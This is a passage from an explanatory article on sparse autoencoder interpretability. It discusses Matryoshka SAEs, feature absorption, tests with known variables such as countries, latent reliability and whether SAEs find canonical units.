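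A latent's effects can also vary from prompt to prompt. Hoang and colleagues deleted each country latent in up to 64 contexts and compared the resulting changes in the output. Of the 10,632 latents with enough data, only 25 consistently pushed the output in one direction. The words that compete with "France" depend on the prompt, so this variation isn't necessarily a failure of isolation, and a researcher can't reject a latent just because it has no fixed effect on the output.

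### What might raise the score

**Matryoshka SAEs** are the most direct attempt to prevent absorption. As *Monosemanticity in Recommender Systems* (2026) explains, they train several nested dictionaries at once, each consisting of the first $m$ latents of the next. In its simplest form, the reconstruction loss becomes

$$\sum_{m \in \{m_1 < m_2 < \dots\}} \lVert h - \hat h_{1:m}\rVert_2^2$$

where $\hat h_{1:m}$ uses only the first $m$ latents. Suppose the Asia latent is in the smallest dictionary and the India latent is only in a larger one. The smallest dictionary still has to reconstruct Mumbai, so keeping the Asia latent silent there would increase the loss.

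Karvonen and colleagues report that this design was the only one of their seven whose disentanglement improved as the dictionary grew from 4,000 to 65,000 latents. Absorption worsened with size in every design, but only slightly in this one. However, disentanglement improved mainly on spurious correlation removal, one of the two tests that Chanin's audit recommends dropping.

On the attribute test, width seems to matter little. Vafaii and colleagues report 73.1%, 73.9% and 74.3% for Matryoshka SAEs of three widths. BatchTopK SAEs, which have no nesting, did about as well at a higher L0.

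Reducing absorption may not be enough to raise attribute scores. *C$^{2}$R* (2026) adds a term to the training loss that reduces both splitting and absorption in BatchTopK SAEs, but the SAEs' attribute scores stayed about the same. Something other than absorption may limit those scores, or the new term may help more with first letters, which the absorption measure uses, than with countries and continents. Measuring absorption on the attributes would help tell these explanations apart.

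**Training on task data** helped with name completion, but over-splitting and occlusion both still appeared in SAEs trained on the task. The Llama2-7B SAE stayed at about the do-nothing score even when it was trained only on sentences about the tested kinds of entity.

**Adding labels during training** would address the cause directly, for example by penalising an SAE when its country latents fail to predict the country. Concept bottleneck models take this approach fully, with a person choosing the concept for each unit before training starts. But an SAE trained with country labels would no longer be an unsupervised method for finding the country, and a good country score would be little evidence about its other latents. A fair test would have to use variables that were not labelled in training.

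### Whether known variables are the wrong test

Peng and colleagues argue that SAEs have had disappointing results because they were used for the wrong tasks. In detection and steering, a person names a concept first, and there are good ways to act on a named concept without an SAE. SAEs are more useful when nobody knows which concept to look for.

In one example, researchers trained an SAE on numerical representations of news headlines, kept the latents that predicted how many readers clicked, and asked a language model to describe them. This gave more statistically significant hypotheses about what predicts clicks than methods without an SAE. In another example, a language model had written a line of verse ending in "grab it". A latent for "rabbit" was active before the model began the next line, which suggested that it had already planned the rhyme, and further interventions supported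 this.

Peng and colleagues add that unreliable latents can still be useful for discovery. Once a latent has suggested a concept, researchers can label the headlines for that concept directly, without the latent, and check whether the concept predicts clicks.

This is convincing for discoveries about text, but less so for discoveries about a language model's internal computation, because the follow-up experiment often intervenes on the same latents. If the "rabbit" latent also carried other information, changing the latent could alter the poem because of that information instead. A test with known variables estimates how often that happens. It is meant to calibrate the tool, so it doesn't matter that better methods exist for finding a city's country.

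Follow-up checks also can't reveal what the dictionary left out. A researcher who used the occluded SAEs to find out what the name mover head represents would have found the indirect object and might never have suspected that the subject mattered just as much.

There is some direct evidence that latents are unreliable for concepts that nobody named in advance. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) had a language model write new texts similar to those that activate a latent, without first describing the latent in words, and checked whether the new texts also activated it. Of 1,347 easily interpreted latents in a Gemma Scope SAE, 82 were active on at most half of the new texts, and 23 on at most a fifth. People rated 79% of the new texts that failed to activate the latent as indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% of those that did activate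 it.

Most of these latents were fairly reliable, but a latent can have large gaps even when its description looks right. The 6% failure rate may understate the rate for the whole dictionary, because Tian and colleagues had to exclude about four fifths of the latents they sampled, including rare ones. In all seven SAE designs they compared, average reliability fell as dictionaries got wider.

A low score may reflect a biased choice of known variables, a risk that Makelov and colleagues compare to "judging a fish by its ability to climb a tree". But if a test uses only variables that a supervised method can isolate, the bias may favour SAEs. Researchers tend to choose common, clear concepts such as countries, and in synthetic data SAEs mostly recovered the most common features. An SAE that fails on those is less likely to succeed on rare, unnamed concepts, though it still could.

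Discovery is also difficult because different SAEs give different lists of concepts. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested whether an SAE finds a unique and complete set of basic units. When they added latents from a larger SAE to a smaller one, some supplied information the smaller one lacked, so the smaller SAE was incomplete. They also trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first and found that many of the first SAE's latents were combinations of simpler ones. In earlier work with this method, a latent for Einstein split into parts that included "German", "physicist" and "starts with E".

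"The country" may therefore be one latent in one dictionary, several in another, and part of a more specific latent in a third. Leask and colleagues recommend choosing an SAE size that suits the task. For a known variable, this means trying several widths and choosing one on validation data before concluding that the method has failed. An unnamed concept has no validation score to guide the choice, so a researcher should at least check that the concept reappears in SAEs of other sizes.
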